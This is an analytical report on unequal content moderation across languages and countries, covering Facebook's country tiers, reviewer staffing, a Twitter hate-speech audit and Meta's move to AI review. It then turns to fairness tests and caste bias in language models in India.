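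Cases coded as English ended in a summary decision 49% of the time, compared with 28% for other languages. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. Among the 72 fully reviewed cases with a clear result, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of English cases and 73% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The language coding makes the difference in procedure hard to interpret. The language was unclear in 75 of the 147 cases, and Chala counted all of these as English, so only 18 of the 93 cases in the "English" group were known to be in English. Chala's estimate, based on where the cases came from, implies that around 50 of the 75 were in another language or in more than one.

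Chala argues that this mixing would hide a difference between languages rather than create one. That is true if both kinds of decision are equally likely to omit the language. But summary decisions are shorter and may mention it less often. If so, more of them would end up in the "English" group, and English would appear to have an advantage even if it had none.

A summary decision also isn't clearly better for the user. It may be quicker, but Meta often restores a post as soon as the Board selects the case for full review, as it did in the Somaliland case. A full review includes public comments and can lead to recommendations that help other speakers of the language, whereas a summary decision sets no precedent.

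Larger inequalities may arise before a case reaches the Board. In 2021, more than two-thirds of appeals came from richer countries in the Global North, according to an earlier study that Chala cites. Users elsewhere may not know the Board exists or may have trouble appealing to it. The 147 decisions contain no information about people who never appealed.

### How broken reporting distorts a company's figures

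Facebook's figures for Myanmar and Ethiopia gave the share of removed posts that its software found before any user reported them. That share can rise when users cannot report harm. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be in two languages, each with 1,000 hateful posts.

| | Reporting works | Reporting barely works |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that software finds and removes first | 400 | 95 |
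| Posts removed after a user's report | 200 | 5 |
| All hateful posts removed | 600 | 100 |
| Share of removed posts found by software first | 67% | 95% |
| Hateful posts still online | 400 | 900 |

A language can have the better published figure even though nine out of ten hateful posts in it are still online. Something similar may have happened at Facebook. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* cites a legal disclosure by Frances Haugen, which alleged that the company boasted that, of the hate speech it identified, it found over 90% before users did, while internal records showed that it removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech. Both percentages can be correct, because only the second counts the posts that Facebook missed.

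Appeals distort the count of wrongful removals in the same way. If a company estimates its errors from successful appeals, it misses mistakes when the user does not appeal, software closes the appeal or a tired reviewer rejects it. Until the Oversight Board stepped in, Meta's records on the Somaliland posts would have shown four removals upheld on appeal. BSR found that users who did not appeal against wrongful removals in May 2021 also kept the strikes on their accounts, which could reduce the audience for their later posts.

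A company can avoid this distortion by having native speakers label random samples of posts and of removals in each language. Meta said in 2022 that it tracked the overall prevalence of hate speech, but BSR found no figures for individual countries or targeted groups. As a result, Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021, although organisations that monitor antisemitism had found clear violations that were still online.

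## Who reviews posts in each language, and can AI replace them?

Every platform has to decide how many reviewers to hire for each language and where to build classifiers first. Platforms rarely explain these decisions, so most of what outsiders know comes from the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021, staffing figures that large platforms publish in the EU, and an audit of Twitter. In 2026 Meta began giving much of its reviewers' work to AI, and some of its employees dispute the company's account of how well this works outside English.

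### How Facebook ranked countries

At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted the world's countries into four tiers that determined how closely it would watch for problems around their elections. The table is based on Platformer's *The tier list*, which draws on Haugen's documents.

| Tier | Countries | What Facebook provided |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" for continuous monitoring, dashboards, alerts to election officials |
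| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Much the same, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 countries | No war rooms |
| Three | All others | Review of election posts only if moderators passed them on |

Facebook also kept a list of countries where it thought its platform could contribute to violence. It lacked the necessary tools for some countries ranked high on either list. In 2020 it had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, all of which it rated among the highest-risk countries. India was in the top election tier, but employees who investigated a Hindu nationalist network there wrote that Facebook never flagged much of the network's content because it lacked classifiers in Hindi and Bengali. Facebook also planned to place language experts in priority countries, but by December 2020 it had done so in only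 some tier-one countries and no tier-two countries.

One reason for these gaps was that Facebook typically needed a year, according to an internal note, to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement once a country became a priority. The note recommended building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using quicker tools where violence was likely to be temporary. A company that follows this advice will often start too late, since it can't always tell in advance which conflicts will last.

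Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the ranking followed the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company considers how severe and widespread a harm is and whether the company can design an effective remedy. That is a reasonable defence of having some ranking, because no company can build everything at once. But Facebook did not publish its criteria or let outsiders review them, so people in a tier-three country could not argue that their country belonged in a higher tier.

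Meta explained in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) that it also gives weight to events that could worsen existing tensions, such as elections, outbreaks of violence and the risk of atrocities. Its *Human rights report* (2026) describes a Crisis Policy Protocol that it applied in 2025 to Kashmir, Indonesia and youth-led protests in Madagascar and Serbia, among other situations. Such a protocol can quickly direct attention to a country, but it cannot create a classifier or trained reviewers where none exist.

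The leaked documents also contain figures on spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a 2020 summary showing that 84% of Facebook's efforts against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) repeats a figure from The Atlantic that 13% of staff hours went to the rest of the world. This matches Shahid and colleagues' figure of 87% of the budget for the United States. About a tenth of Facebook's users lived in the United States, so even the 84% figure implies that Facebook spent more than 45 times as much effort per American user as per user elsewhere. All these figures concern misinformation, and 2020 was an American election year, so efforts against hate speech may have been divided less unevenly. Facebook replied that it had native speakers reviewing posts in over 70 languages and had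 hired more people with local expertise.

Cost also affected how Facebook treated reports from users. In May 2019 an employee wrote that the company was over budget for outside reviewers and would have to use fewer of them. Facebook planned to make it harder to report hate speech, and to close reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. The employee argued that 75% of the hate-speech reports reviewers checked were about posts that broke no rule, and that reviewers should spend the time looking for worse posts. This makes sense where a classifier can find those posts, but in languages without one, reviewers depend on users' reports, so reviewing fewer reports leaves more harmful posts online.

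### Reviewers compared with posts

Since 2023, large platforms have published the number of reviewers for each of the EU's official languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares these numbers for six platforms, using reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. YouTube, TikTok and Meta had at least some reviewers for nearly every official language. Twitter (which became X in 2023), LinkedIn and Snapchat did not, which left about 16 million EU users of Twitter, 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat without a reviewer for their national language.

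To compare the number of reviewers with the amount of content in each language, the researchers estimated volume from all the tweets posted on one day for Twitter and from a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many reviewers as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on Twitter. If English had one reviewer for every 100,000 tweets, these three languages would have had about one for every 1.3 million.

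Low staffing also affected languages from wealthier regions. Twitter had about as many reviewers for Italian as for Bulgarian, although it carried 78 times as much Italian content. It also offered its interface in Greek, Czech and Romanian but had no dedicated reviewers for those languages.

These numbers are a limited measure of fairness because they don't include how well reviewers know a dialect or how many posts each one reads in an hour. A company might also have left out people who work only on posts from Latin America, which would make Spanish and Portuguese seem to have fewer reviewers than they do. The reports centre on European languages, so they can't be used to work out who reviews posts in Amharic, Burmese or Tamil.

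### How much hate speech Twitter removed

In a 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues directly measured what happens to hateful posts, which staffing figures don't show. They used tweets from the same day in September 2022 as HateDay. For each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in a sample that favoured tweets with more likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, which protected religious and ethnic groups, among others. By this definition, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the languages, or about 225,000 a day in total.

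Five months later, the team found that about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% include tweets that users deleted themselves, because Twitter's data did not distinguish those from tweets the company took down. Twitter had certainly removed only 8.6%, by suspending the accounts that posted them.

Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, after the researchers accounted for features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than harmless tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Threats and calls for violence against a group were removed no more often than other hate speech, with 12 of 60 removed. Hateful tweets also did not disappear more often when they spread quickly or when all three labellers had recognised them as hateful.

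The table gives the results for the random samples.

| Language or country | Hateful tweets found | Removed after five months |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% |
| French | 181 | 20% |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% |
| German | 74 | 16% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% |
| India | 167 | 19% |
| United States | 52 | 15% |
| Kenya | 59 | 10% |
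| Nigeria | 51 | 8% |

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the gap in removal rates between hateful and other tweets varied by language, and found no more variation than chance could explain. But this is weak evidence that Twitter treated languages equally, because the samples were small. With 32 hateful tweets in Portuguese and 58 in English, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24% in Portuguese and from about 16% to 38% in English. The data are consistent with equal treatment, but also with Twitter removing hateful tweets twice as often in English as in Portuguese.

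The Arabic figure also looks better than it should, because some of the hateful tweets may have disappeared when Twitter suspended accounts for other reasons. Twitter suspended 27% of the sampled Arabic users who had not posted a hateful tweet, but only 12% of those who had. In English, it suspended 11% of the users who had not posted one.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, partway through the five months, and later cut its moderation staff. The researchers think the earlier team was responsible for most of what they observed, since it stayed for about a month and had not removed even the clearest calls for violence. Excluding accounts that the new management reinstated did not change the results. An earlier study of English tweets from 2020 found an even lower removal rate, 3.6% after one month, so the low rate was probably not limited to that day.

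### Why classifiers are better at ranking than deciding

Twitter could have removed more hate automatically only by also removing many harmless tweets. As in HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave the public classifiers both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1's very low precision may be partly due to its instructions. The labellers looked for direct attacks and incitement, while the researchers told GPT-5.1 that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The model also received only each tweet's text, with no labelled examples. A newer model with better instructions might do well enough to work without human reviewers in some languages, but the audit did not test one.

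The classifiers were much more useful for ranking tweets. When the researchers sorted tweets by score, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. A reviewer who starts at the top will still see many harmless tweets, but far fewer than in a random order. The classifier only sets the reading order, so its mistakes waste the reviewer's time but don't remove anyone's post.

Ranking quality again varied widely between languages. The best classifier's average precision was 31% in French but 8% in Arabic and 2% in Turkish.

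### What would more reviewers achieve?

The audit also includes a simulation of how much hate Twitter's reviewers could stop if a classifier chose what they read. It works in four steps:

- The program gives each tweet a score that rises with the classifier's estimate of hatefulness and with the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes.
- It calculates how many tweets the reviewers can read. Each one reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people judge every tweet, so each reviewer accounts for about 267 tweets a day.
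- The reviewers start with the highest-scoring tweets and continue until their time runs out. They recognise and remove every hateful tweet they reach.
- The program adds up the likes, replies and shares on those hateful tweets and divides by the total for all hateful tweets. This share stands in for the exposure to hate that the reviewers prevented.

Twitter did not publish reviewer numbers by language for 2022, so the researchers used those that X reported for August to October 2023. They assumed that 31% of the reviewers' work concerned hate speech, because X reported that share for its manual decisions in 2024. With this workforce, reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages. X gave no reviewer numbers for Indonesian or Turkish.

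The average combines languages where reviewers prevented a meaningful share of exposure (English, French and German) with languages where they prevented almost none (Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese). About 1,000 reviewers could prevent most exposure in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. One reason is that there are far more tweets in Arabic. A thousand reviewers could read about 267,000 tweets a day, roughly a fifth of German tweets but only about 2% of Arabic ones. The other reason is that the Arabic classifier is worse at ranking hateful tweets near the top.

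Twitter would have needed about 21,700 reviewers to prevent 80% of exposure to hate speech in all eight languages. Their wages would have been about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of its 2021 revenue. If one person judged each tweet instead of three, 7,200 reviewers would be enough, at 2.6% of revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets would cost much more (16.6% of revenue with three reviewers per tweet), because two-thirds of hateful tweets attracted no reaction in their first ten minutes. The top 11% of hateful tweets attracted 80% of the reactions, so reviewers can prevent most exposure by concentrating on a small number of tweets.

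Some of the assumptions make reviewers look more effective than they would be. The simulation ranks tweets partly by their reactions in the first ten minutes and then counts those reactions as prevented, although they would already have happened. The result therefore holds only if later reactions fall on much the same tweets. The costs also exclude training, management and office space. On the other hand, three judgements per tweet is more than most platforms use, and a company with its own data could probably build a better classifier than the public ones.

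### Is money or technology the limit?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. A comparison with scams supports this conclusion. In the random samples for the eight languages, 56% of scam tweets disappeared, compared with 20% of hateful ones. Scam accounts are often automated and may be easier to recognise, but the difference remained large when the researchers accounted for signs of automation. For English, preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of revenue, which a company could pay if it considered the problem important enough.

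The other languages fit the conclusion less well. English, French and German account for about 2.1 of the 7.9 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the cost comes from the remaining five languages, even though the simulation assumes much lower wages for them, such as $4.53 an hour for Arabic compared with $20 for English. These languages are expensive partly because their classifiers rank tweets badly, especially in Arabic and Turkish. Twitter could have compensated by hiring more reviewers, so money was a limit, but the amount it needed depended on how well the classifiers worked.

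None of the eight languages is low-resource. The researchers chose widely used languages that already had a public hate-speech dataset, which leaves out the languages where the technical problem is likely to be worst. If a language has no usable classifier and reviewers read posts in random order, they must read 80% of the posts to find 80% of the hate speech. On the audit's assumptions, that takes 60 reviewers for a language with 20,000 posts a day and 6,000 for one with 2 million. Starting with the most popular posts would reduce these numbers without a classifier, but probably not enough for a large language such as Swahili.

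A platform could therefore review posts in a small language largely by hand, if it could find and train enough speakers. For a larger low-resource language, it would first need labelled data to train a classifier that ranks posts reasonably well. The modest size of the AfriHate datasets suggests that a platform could pay for those labels. The audit makes a good case that money is the main obstacle in the biggest European languages. In low-resource languages, a larger budget is probably necessary, but it would not produce results at once, because labelling and training take time.

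### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is trying to solve the staffing problem differently, by having AI review posts. According to Meta (2026), the systems it announced in March 2026 cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta says they can also add capacity in any language as needed and adapt to regional code words and slang. The company would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied reviewers and describes the new tools as based on large language models.

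Meta promised to compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to switch only when the system had consistently done better than existing methods. People would still make the final decision when users appealed the loss of an account. The early results Meta published included tests on adult sexual solicitation, in which the AI found twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no results for hate speech or for any single language.

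By June, AI was already doing about half of Meta's review work, and the company wanted to raise the share to 90% by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline overstates the plan, which concerns review work, not staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the target applies to specific content formats. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, says the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

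Meta's AI systems still depend on the human moderators they are replacing. The company first used Google's Gemini, then its own model trained on moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). If those moderators misunderstood a dialect, the model may have learned their mistakes. BSR suspected this had happened with Meta's earlier Arabic classifiers. A company that dismisses its moderators in a language also loses people who could label new insults and notice when the model misclassifies them.

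Meta lists among its human rights risks that some languages and dialects may be harder to moderate. It reports that one of its responses in 2025 was to release speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, 500 of them low-resource. These models can turn the speech in a video into text, but another system, such as a classifier, is still needed to identify whether the text is hateful.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that replacing human moderators with AI was causing errors with political consequences, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts, while layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports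 that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

bdnews24 also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. More people may have learned of the group and reported their cases to it, and the totals are not divided by language.

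Meta denied any political bias. It said its latest tests showed that, on average, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on violating content and found 10% more violations. It added that users could appeal.

The employees and Meta could both be right. Employees know about particular failures that would not show up in a company-wide average, but they hear mostly about cases that go wrong, and they may fear for their jobs. Meta has data on far more decisions but has published only two percentages, both of which support a change that saves it money.

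### Why an average says little about one language

An average error rate across all decisions mostly reflects the languages with the most decisions. In the invented example below, human reviewers are wrong 5% of the time in every language. The AI is wrong 4% of the time in large languages and 7.5% of the time in small ones.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
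| Large languages | 900,000 | 45,000 | 36,000 | 20% fewer |
| Small languages | 100,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 50% more |
| All languages | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,500 | 13% fewer |

Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes overall even if mistakes affecting speakers of small languages rose by 50%. Nobody outside the company knows whether the real figures look like this, but Sabadin and colleagues found that the more capable open systems helped some languages much more than others.

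An average can also hide differences between kinds of content. If most of the decisions in Meta's tests concerned scams, the AI could be worse than people at judging hate speech and still make fewer mistakes overall. The result also depends on which reviewers Meta compared the AI with. In the Somaliland case, eight human reviews of four harmless posts were all wrong, and a system that made 13% fewer mistakes than those reviewers would still perform poorly.

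Comparing AI with human reviewers could also understate its value. Where a platform has no reviewers for a language, the realistic alternative to AI may be no review at all. Even an inaccurate model could help there by picking out posts for a few local speakers to read. Meta's expansion beyond 80 languages may therefore help most in the languages where the company has the least evidence about the results.

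Meta could settle most of the dispute by publishing figures for each language. Native speakers would first label a random sample of posts in each language, and Meta would then compare the AI with its human reviewers on those same posts. It would need to report precision and recall separately for each major rule, along with the number of posts and remaining reviewers in each language, so that outsiders could see where it had cut staff and how error rates changed afterwards.

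Such a test would be fairly cheap. Native speakers would need to find roughly 100 hateful posts to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. At the prevalence in the Twitter audit, they would have to read about 33,000 posts, which would take around 1,000 hours in total if three people judge each post and each person judges 100 posts an hour. This would cost between about $5,000 and $20,000 per language at the wages assumed in the audit. Testing 200 languages would cost at most about $4 million, far less than the billions of dollars a year that Meta reportedly expects to save.

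## How can a system that is fair in one country be unfair in another?

A fairness test compares only the groups its designers thought to include, which in the United States are usually defined by sex and race. A company whose system passes such a test may launch it in India without knowing how it treats people of different castes, the ranked groups into which many Indians are born. Dalits, formerly called "untouchables", still face discrimination and violence, including hatred online.

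### What a fairness test compares

A fairness test divides people into groups and compares either the decisions they receive or the mistakes a system makes about them. Suppose a program screens job applicants from groups A and B. The criterion of equal selection rates requires it to accept the same share of each group:

accepted from A ÷ all applicants from A = accepted from B ÷ all applicants from B

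The criterion of equal error rates requires it to make mistakes equally often in each group. For qualified applicants, this means:

qualified but refused in A ÷ all qualified in A = qualified but refused in B ÷ all qualified in B

A full test of error rates also compares how often the program accepts unqualified people.

A program can meet one fairness criterion, equal error rates across groups, and fail another, equal acceptance rates. Suppose half of group A's applicants are qualified but only a quarter of group B's, and the program wrongly refuses 10% of the qualified people in each group and accepts nobody else. It then accepts 45% of A's applicants and 22.5% of B's. People who think unequal schooling explains the difference in qualifications may consider this unfair, while an employer looking for a particular skill may not.

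Both criteria depend on the choice of groups. In the invented example below, the program evaluates 1,000 qualified applicants, 200 of them from one caste group.

| Qualified applicants | Men refused | Women refused | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the caste group | 26 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| Others | 24 of 400 | 24 of 400 | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Total | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

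The program wrongly refuses 10% of men and 10% of women, so it passes a test that compares the sexes. Yet people from the caste group are more than four times as likely as others to be refused a job they are qualified for. Testing more applicants would not reveal this, because the company would still be comparing men with women. Someone has to know to ask about caste, and the company then needs a way to measure how the program treats each group. In a country where caste plays no part in people's lives, the same program could be fair by every comparison that matters there.

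### Why American fairness tests fit India badly

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* that adding caste to the list of groups would not be enough. The Google Research team interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts, 24 of them based in India. All had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. The team also studied news reports, policy documents and the use of algorithms in India since 2009.

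The groups at risk are large. Dalits made up about 17% of India's population and Adivasis, the country's Indigenous peoples, about 8%. Together they outnumbered the population of the United States. Religion, disability, class and region also affect how Indians treat one another, and the same person can be disadvantaged in several of these ways.

Indian data often leave people out or describe the wrong person. At the time of the study, half the population had no internet access, and most of those people were women, villagers or Adivasis. Men sometimes answered surveys for women in their households, and the surveyors recorded the answers as the women's. One interviewee had studied women who borrowed in the names of male relatives because they expected credit-scoring software to be biased against women. When these women repaid their loans, the men got the good credit record. A lender using such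 records to compare error rates by sex would get the wrong answer, even though American fairness tests cover sex.

Fairness researchers often look for stand-ins, such as a name or postcode, that reveal someone's group. American postcodes can indicate race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Indian surnames can reveal caste and religion, but researchers have no large public dataset of Indian names comparable to the US census. Some stand-ins change meaning even within India. One interviewee said a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but makes its owner "the richest in town" in a village.

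People in India also have fewer ways to contest a decision. Interviewees said companies often failed to recognise a complaint unless an activist contacted their staff directly, as happened in Myanmar. Some AI systems had replaced the local officials who used to help people sort out problems. If a central server stops someone's welfare payments, that person may not know whom to ask.

Nearly all the interviewees suggested using reservations, India's own method of correcting injustice, which sets quotas for disadvantaged groups in areas such as university admissions. A quota fixes a group's share of places, which can conflict with equal selection rates. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, equal selection rates would give it about 5% of the places, while a 15% quota would give it three times as many. An auditor who tested for equal selection rates would report a bias in the group's favour,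 although India's constitution provides for such quotas.

These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often, because Sambasivan and colleagues found some of the experts through personal contacts and did not measure any system's error rates. Their warning that better models alone could be "window dressing" still follows from the problems they describe, since a more accurate model does not help someone who is missing from the data or cannot appeal. Interviewees also described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes, so a company that hires Indian engineers may still have nobody who thinks to ask about caste.

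### Do language models treat castes differently?

Since 2025, researchers have tested many large language models for caste bias. One set of results, from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), closely resembles the invented example. *ImplicitBBQ* gave 11 models short stories about two people, with hints about their backgrounds. For example, one person might wear a *janeu*, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, the highest-ranked caste group. The models had to say which person had some good or bad quality. The stories did not contain the answer, so the right response was "unknown".

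The team's bias score is the share of questions on which a model picks a person, multiplied by how strongly those picks favour the stereotype. If a model picks someone on 80% of questions, and 90% of those picks fit the stereotype, its score is 0.8 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.64. A score of 0 means no overall lean, and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype.

The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.60 for caste and 0.11 for religion. The team found the least bias for gender, although three of the models scored above 0.3. When the researchers added fairness instructions and five worked examples, the average for gender fell to 0.01, but caste stayed at 0.23. A company that then checked only gender would conclude that it had solved the problem. Even without the added instructions and examples, two commercial models scored lower on caste than the open ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku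 scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. The caste results rest on a small set of hints, which only ten people in India had checked.

Bias could cost users money when they ask a chatbot for advice. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) wrote 39,150 requests from imaginary technology workers asking what salary, pay rise or fee to expect. The requests in each comparison differed only in one detail about the worker's identity. The 87 details covered caste, religion, region, gender, disability and whether the worker came from a city or a village. The researchers wrote every request in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Sarvam 105B, which was developed in India.

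The models' answers to otherwise identical requests differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the gap between 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees. This average covers all six kinds of identity, regardless of which person got the higher figure, so it does not measure how much Dalits lose. It also includes any random changes that a different wording would have caused. Nair and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the same groups kept getting lower figures, and they describe the differences as systematic.

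*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's default financial advice, given to people who did not mention caste, was much the same as its advice to people from the "General" castes, the official term for those outside the groups entitled to caste quotas. Explicit labels for marginalised castes seemed to cause the differences in advice. The gap between men and women remained when caste was mentioned, so a woman from a marginalised caste could face both disadvantages.

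In *Sima AIunty* (2026), Naik, Kar and colleagues had five models rate possible marriage partners, using 200 real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site and changing only the caste and income in each. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, and rated Dalits lower still. BharatGPT, a small model built for Indian users, also rated Dalits lower, so developing a model locally did not prevent the bias. However, the researchers told the models to answer from the viewpoint of someone from a traditional family, and a model that only described such families' prejudices accurately would have given similar ratings. The ratings would still harm users if a matchmaking service used them to decide whom to recommend.

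Models can also leave people out. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and funerals in four Indian states. In funeral stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the General castes' share was 57 percentage points higher than their share of the state's population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story sometimes reduced the gap and sometimes overcorrected it. In Odisha, 18.2% of the stories meant to mention caste contained caste names the researchers could not trace.

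*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a smaller audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, gives examples of how this affects individuals. When the auditor asked Gemini to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", it removed the word "Dalit", which many people use as a chosen political identity. MIT Technology Review, as excerpted by The Living Library, reported that ChatGPT changed a Dalit applicant's surname to "Sharma", a name associated with privileged castes, while helping with a cover letter. These examples do not show how often such changes happen, but an engineer who did not know what the names meant could easily mistake the changes for harmless editing.

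### Why some tests find no caste bias

Studies of hiring have found less bias. *Invisible Filters* (2025) changed the names on transcripts of Indian job interviews, then had language models score the transcripts on four qualities, such as hireability and storytelling. Names that signalled caste or region had no significant effect on any score. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave résumés for 14 kinds of job to four open-weight models and tried 80 names on each. Overall, résumés with surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories that include most Dalits and Adivasis, did not get significantly different scores from those with other surnames.

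Individual scores still varied widely. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from an IT résumé, one model gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname belonged to the Scheduled group, 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy", whose surname did not, 78. On a legal résumé, another model scored the applicant with the disadvantaged group's surname 23 points higher than the other. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs after seeing the results, and some large gaps will occur by chance among thousands of scores. The pairs show that the models are unreliable, which is bad for any applicant, but they do not show a bias against one caste.

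The hiring results are compatible with the others, because a surname is a weaker signal than the word "Dalit" and a résumé gives a model plenty of other information to use. In ImplicitBBQ, the average bias of the open models fell from 0.31 to 0.03 when the story contained the answer. Caste bias therefore seems most likely when a user states their caste, or when a model has little else to base its answer on. A company can't assume that a model that does well in a hiring test will also do well in salary advice or matchmaking.

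Caste is well known, so a lack of local knowledge cannot be the main reason for failing to test for caste bias. Money is not an obvious obstacle either, since India was ChatGPT's largest market by December 2025, with 73 million daily users, according to figures cited by Nair and colleagues. OpenAI's benchmark for Indian languages and culture, IndQA, includes Hinglish, but it tests what models know, not whether they treat castes equally. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate says India has no binding requirement to audit AI for caste bias, and wants Dalit scholars and organisations to help design such tests. Their help would be most useful on details that outsiders get wrong, such as which surnames signal caste in a particular state.

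### Would a universal standard protect minorities better?

Asking local people what is fair can produce a discriminatory system if most of them accept discrimination. Many families in India would tell a matchmaking company that a good match means someone of the same caste. A company that followed their advice would build caste prejudice into its product. The company would avoid this by applying the same rule against discrimination in every country.

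This is a good reason to keep the rule universal, but a company still needs local knowledge to apply it. A worldwide ban on discrimination by birth doesn't protect Dalits if the company only compares men with women. UN human rights bodies already treat caste discrimination as comparable to racism, so testing for it does not require a special Indian standard. The objection is stronger when people disagree about the criterion itself, as they may over quotas. Local law and public debate can then legitimately affect the answer, but a majority's wish to exclude a minority should not.

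### Is it safe to record caste?

To compare error rates by caste, a company needs to know people's castes, and a list of Dalit customers or job applicants could help others discriminate against them. Sambasivan and colleagues raise this risk. Their interviewees described cities that made Dalit sanitation workers carry trackers with cameras and microphones, which led some women to avoid using the toilet. People who have experienced such surveillance have reason to distrust a company that asks about their caste.

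Many tests need no personal data. RupeeBias used imaginary workers, and a company can do the same with its own product before launch. This method would not detect every problem, such as real applicants missing from the data, so a company may eventually need information from real people. Instead of recording everyone's caste, it can ask a small number of volunteers and have an independent organisation keep their answers. In the invented hiring example, 100 qualified volunteers from the caste group and 100 others would be enough to detect the gap of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

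Refusing to record caste also doesn't stop a model from inferring it. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested whether models could use names to tell which members of parliament belonged to Scheduled Castes and which to Scheduled Tribes. Accuracy was 98.8% for the first group and 100% for the second, although the models may have recognised some of these politicians. The study also found that names often reveal caste in Bihar but lack consistent caste markers in Rajasthan. The case for using imaginary people is strongest where names reveal little, because a list of real people's castes would create a new danger there.

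### Can a company test for every community?

India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, and national categories can miss the groups that matter locally. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) identified 37 relevant groups in the small state of Goa alone, including seafarers, tenants and migrants returning from the Gulf. Even the three Goans who judged 370 possible stereotypes suggested by a language model agreed only moderately, though 316 of the stereotypes were recognised by at least two of them.

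The Goan study also found that a bias test can give false reassurance. The researchers gave five models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and counted how often each model rated the stereotyped one as more likely. In English, most models clearly favored the stereotyped sentences. In Konkani, Goa's official language, they favored each version about half the time, which looks like fairness. Barbosa and colleagues used control sentences to show that the general multilingual models were too weak in Konkani to favor either version consistently.

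Official statistics may not settle which groups a fairness test should cover. India's government plans to let people describe their caste in their own words in the next census. A member of a panel on disadvantaged castes warned that the results could be unusable because officials have no legal power to merge different entries for the same caste, as Preetha Nair reports in *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors* (2026).

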